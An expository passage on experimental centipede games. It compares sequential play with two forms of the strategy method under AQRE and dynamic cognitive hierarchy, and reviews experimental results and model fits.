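At β = 0, players choose at random among their options. If the first mover decides at each node whether to take or pass, the game ends at node 1 with probability 1/2. If the first mover instead picks a stopping point in advance, only one of the four options is to take at node 1, so the probability is 1/4.

The presentation also changes the prediction for later nodes. If a game without a take counts as ending at node 7, random play ends on average at node 1.98 when players move in turn and at node 3.13 when they pick stopping points. The payoffs and possible outcomes are the same in both cases.

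The full strategy method doesn't have this effect. Four of the eight plans start with a take, two start with a pass and then a take, and so on. Choosing a plan at random is therefore equivalent to tossing a coin at every node.

### Cheap mistakes at distant nodes

When β is above zero, the full strategy method also changes the AQRE prediction. In the four-move game of 1992, a second mover who has reached node 4 loses $1.60 by passing. A second mover who chooses a plan in advance loses the $1.60 only if the first mover never takes. If there is a 55 percent chance of that, planning to pass at node 4 costs 88 cents on average, so the logit rule makes this mistake more common.

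The table gives the predicted take probabilities for that game at β = 1.70 per dollar, the value that best fits the original data. If no one takes, the game counts as ending at node 5.

| How players choose | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Average ending node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In turn | .246 | .316 | .684 | .938 | 2.4 |
| Full plan in advance | .142 | .198 | .398 | .803 | 3.0 |
| Stopping point in advance | .064 | .102 | .414 | .816 | 3.4 |

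When players choose a stopping point in advance, the chance of a pass at node 4 rises from 6 to 18 percent. Passing at node 3 is better than taking if the second mover takes less than six times in seven (.857), and the probability of a take falls from .938 to .816. First movers therefore pass more often at node 3, which makes passing more attractive at node 2 and, in turn, at node 1. The full strategy method produces nearly the same probabilities at nodes 3 and 4, but more taking at the first two nodes because several of its plans start with a take.

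The prediction of .064 at node 1 happens to be close to the 7 percent observed in 1992, and is far below the AQRE minimum of .235 when players move in turn. But the 1992 subjects did move in turn, so the lower prediction doesn't make the theory fit that experiment.

### Dynamic cognitive hierarchy

Models based on levels of reasoning can also make the presentation matter, though with a different pattern. *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form* (Lin and Palfrey, 2024) develops the dynamic cognitive hierarchy model. As in the ordinary cognitive hierarchy model, players best respond to a mixture of all lower levels in their true proportions, but they also use Bayes' rule to revise their beliefs about the opponent's level after each move.

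In one six-move game that Hu and colleagues later used, for example, the first mover can take 470 points at node 5. Passing yields 450 points if the second mover takes at node 6 and 630 if the second mover passes. The first mover therefore risks 20 points to gain 160, so passing is better if the chance of a pass at node 6 is above one in nine.

Suppose the levels follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.25, the value Hu and colleagues estimated from a pilot experiment. A level-2 first mover then believes that four ninths of second movers are at level 0 and five ninths are at level 1. Level-1 second movers pass until node 6, where they take.

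If the players move in turn, a level-0 second mover is equally likely to take or pass at nodes 2 and 4, and so passes at both with probability 1/4. By node 5, the level-2 first mover believes the chance of facing a level-0 player is only 1/6. A level-0 player would pass at node 6 half the time, so the first mover puts the chance of a pass at 1/12 and takes.

If the players choose stopping points, a level-0 second mover picks at random from four plans, two of which continue past node 4. The chance of facing a level-0 player at node 5 is 2/7 and the chance of a pass at node 6 is 1/7, so the same first mover now passes.

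Lin and Palfrey proved that in centipede games whose prizes grow at a steady, moderate rate, players never take later when they move in turn than when they pick stopping points, whatever the distribution of levels. The difference shrinks as random players become rarer.

Battigalli (2026), in *Reduced strategies and cognitive hierarchies in the extensive and normal form*, traced the effect to how plans merge. In one of his examples, player 1 can stop, which gives both players 2, or let player 2 make two choices in a row. Both players get 7 if player 2 makes both choices correctly and nothing otherwise. A random player 2 succeeds one time in four, so continuing is worth 1.75 and player 1 should stop. If player 2 instead makes a single choice among the three possible results, a random player 2 succeeds one time in three, so continuing is worth 2.33 and player 1 should continue.

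Battigalli also showed that the full strategy method leaves the cognitive hierarchy prediction unchanged. Random players behave the same way under it as when they move in turn. The other players best respond, and multiplying a payoff difference by the chance of reaching a node doesn't change which action is better. Dynamic cognitive hierarchy therefore predicts that only the reduced strategy method delays taking. The multiplication does change how often a logit player errs, so AQRE generally predicts later taking under both forms of the strategy method. An experiment has to include the full strategy method to distinguish the two theories.

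### Earlier comparisons

Most earlier experiments compared moving in turn with only one form of the strategy method, and their findings varied. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, surveyed 29 comparisons across many kinds of games. Sixteen found no difference, four found one, and nine gave mixed results. An early test of their own found no difference between the methods in how second movers in two-person games responded to favourable and unfavourable actions.

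Nagel and Tang suspected that people play the centipede game differently depending on how it is presented, but they collected no data from sequential play. Kawagoe and Takizawa tested for a difference with the 1992 game and a constant-pot game and found none. Hu and colleagues point out that the participants in that test played the same game in one presentation and then the other, so they may have repeated their choices.

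García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík (2020), in *Hot versus cold behavior in centipede games*, used different subjects for each method. For the "cold" treatment, they took four games from their sixteen-game study, in which subjects had picked stopping points. For the "hot" treatment, they recruited 352 more subjects, who took turns moving and played one of the four games ten times. Behaviour differed significantly between the methods in two of the four games, and in both, the hot subjects stopped earlier.

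Those two games were the six-move game of 1992 and a constant-pot game; in the other two, the pot rose and fell irregularly. Lin and Palfrey reanalysed the first round, before subjects in sequential play could learn from results. Their theory predicts earlier taking in sequential play in three of the games and makes no firm prediction for the fourth. Subjects did take earlier in those three, although one of the differences was only marginally significant (*p* = .084). In the fourth, they took slightly later in sequential play.

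The finding for the 1992 game is less secure than the one for the constant-pot game. In their online supplement, García-Pola and colleagues compared the methods again using all ten rounds. The difference remained significant in the constant-pot game but not in the 1992 game (*p* = .12 in one test and .16 in another). They found almost no trend over the rounds in either game, so learning is unlikely to explain the change.

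AQRE also predicts that players will take later when they pick a stopping point, so these results don't favour one theory over the other. The dirty-faces game provides somewhat better evidence for dynamic cognitive hierarchy. In this game, players see each other's faces but not their own, and try to work out from the others' actions whether their own face is dirty. Lin (2024) had people play two equivalent versions, and the differences in behaviour matched the theory's predictions.

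### Three methods with the same subjects

Hu and colleagues tested all three methods in one experiment. Their 192 subjects, at Caltech and the University of California, Irvine, each played six games of six moves under every method. They kept the same role throughout and met a new opponent in each game within a method. The screen always showed the same game tree, and the methods differed only in how subjects entered their choices. Each subject received the earnings from one randomly chosen game per method, at 2 cents a point.

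The researchers first ran a pilot with 16 people in Taiwan to estimate the distribution of levels. For each of three types of game, they then picked one version in which dynamic cognitive hierarchy predicted that the reduced method would have a large effect and one in which it predicted a small effect.

The table shows the average ending node, counting a game in which neither player took as 7. For the two strategy methods, Hu and colleagues worked out where each game would have ended if the players had faced the same opponents as in sequential play.

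| Game | Predicted effect | Direct response | Full strategy | Reduced strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both prizes grow by 50 points per pass | Small | 4.60 | 4.31 | 4.91 |
| Both prizes grow by 80 points per pass | Large | 5.40 | 5.49 | 5.38 |
| Prizes double, ratio 2.5 to 1 | Small | 5.36 | 5.34 | 5.39 |
| Prizes double, ratio 4 to 1 | Large | 4.65 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
| Constant pot, smaller share falls 60% per pass | Small | 1.23 | 1.51 | 1.41 |
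| Constant pot, smaller share falls 20% per pass | Large | 1.92 | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| All six games | | 3.86 | 3.86 | 4.00 |

Across all six games, play ended significantly later under the reduced method than under direct response (*p* = .044) or the full method (*p* = .025), after correcting for three comparisons. The direct and full methods didn't differ. Dynamic cognitive hierarchy predicts this pattern.

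The effect is small, about a seventh of a node. The tests treat the 576 games as separate observations although every subject played in six of them, so the *p*-values may be too small. Within individual versions of the game, play ended significantly later under the reduced method than under direct response only when the pot was constant, and significantly later than under the full method only when the pot grew by 50 points per pass.

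One result contradicts dynamic cognitive hierarchy and is in the direction that AQRE predicts. In the constant-pot game where the smaller share fell by 60 percent, play ended significantly later under the full method than under direct response (*p* = .001).

The sizes of the effects don't match the theory either. Compared with direct response, the reduced method delayed the end of the game by 0.12 of a node in the three games chosen for large predicted effects and by 0.17 in the three chosen for small ones.

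The order of the methods complicates the comparison with sequential play. Subjects always played the sequential games last, because playing in turn showed them how each game ended, and the researchers wanted no such feedback before the other two methods. By then, the subjects had seen every game twice. They also learned some results during the sequential games, which could have led them to take earlier.

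The comparison between the two strategy methods is more reliable. Half the sessions started with the full method and half with the reduced one, neither method gave feedback, and the order made no significant difference. If subjects tried to be consistent, using the same people throughout could have made the effect look smaller than it is.

### How well the models fit

Hu and colleagues fitted AQRE, dynamic cognitive hierarchy and a hybrid of the two to the choices. The hybrid, which Lin introduced in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (2022), combines the beliefs of dynamic cognitive hierarchy with the noisy responses of AQRE. It has two parameters, the average level and the precision β, while the other models have one each. The table gives the log-likelihoods.

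| Method | AQRE | Dynamic cognitive hierarchy | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct response | −975 | −1009 | −920 |
| Full strategy | −1789 | −1939 | −1786 |
| Reduced strategy | −1194 | −1311 | −1166 |
| All three together | −3986 | −4270 | −3927 |

Dynamic cognitive hierarchy fits worst under every method, even though it correctly predicted which method would delay taking. Without noise, all players above level 0 in the model best respond, so any other choice must come from a player who chooses at random. Adding noise improves the pooled fit by 343 points.

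AQRE comes much closer to the hybrid, but the remaining gap of 59 points is statistically significant. With all six games combined, the two perform almost equally well only under the full strategy method (*p* = .204). The hybrid's estimated average level there is 7.3, about twice the estimate under the other methods. Players at such high levels have nearly correct beliefs about the population, so the hybrid behaves much like an equilibrium model.

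AQRE's weakness under direct response is clearest in the game with doubling prizes and a ratio of 4 to 1, which is the six-move game of 1992 with payoffs 20 percent smaller. At the β that best fits the whole experiment, 0.75 per dollar, AQRE predicts an average ending node of 3.0 when players move in turn, but the observed average was 4.6. It predicts 4.5 with full plans and 5.2 with stopping points, and the observed averages were 4.5 and 4.7.

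In this game, AQRE predicts that changing the method moves the ending by two nodes, but the change made almost no difference. The prediction is good for full plans, but for stopping points AQRE predicts that the game ends later than it did. The largest error is in sequential play, where AQRE again predicts far too much taking at the first nodes.

Hu and colleagues also asked whether the hybrid could explain why the effects appeared in unexpected games. With parameters estimated from the pilot data, the hybrid predicts the largest effects of the reduced method in two games: the game that grew by 50 points per pass and the constant-pot game in which the smaller share fell by 20 percent. In those two games, the reduced method delayed the ending by 0.31 of a node relative to direct response and by 0.42 relative to the full method. In the other four, the delay was 0.06 relative to direct response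 and practically zero relative to the full method.

The difference between the two groups of games is clearly significant only in the comparison with the full method (*p* = .003, against .057 for direct response). The researchers turned to the hybrid after the simpler model failed to predict the sizes of the effects. The hybrid's pilot estimates come from 16 people who played only games with steadily growing prizes, and its best-fitting β in the main experiment was less than half the pilot value.
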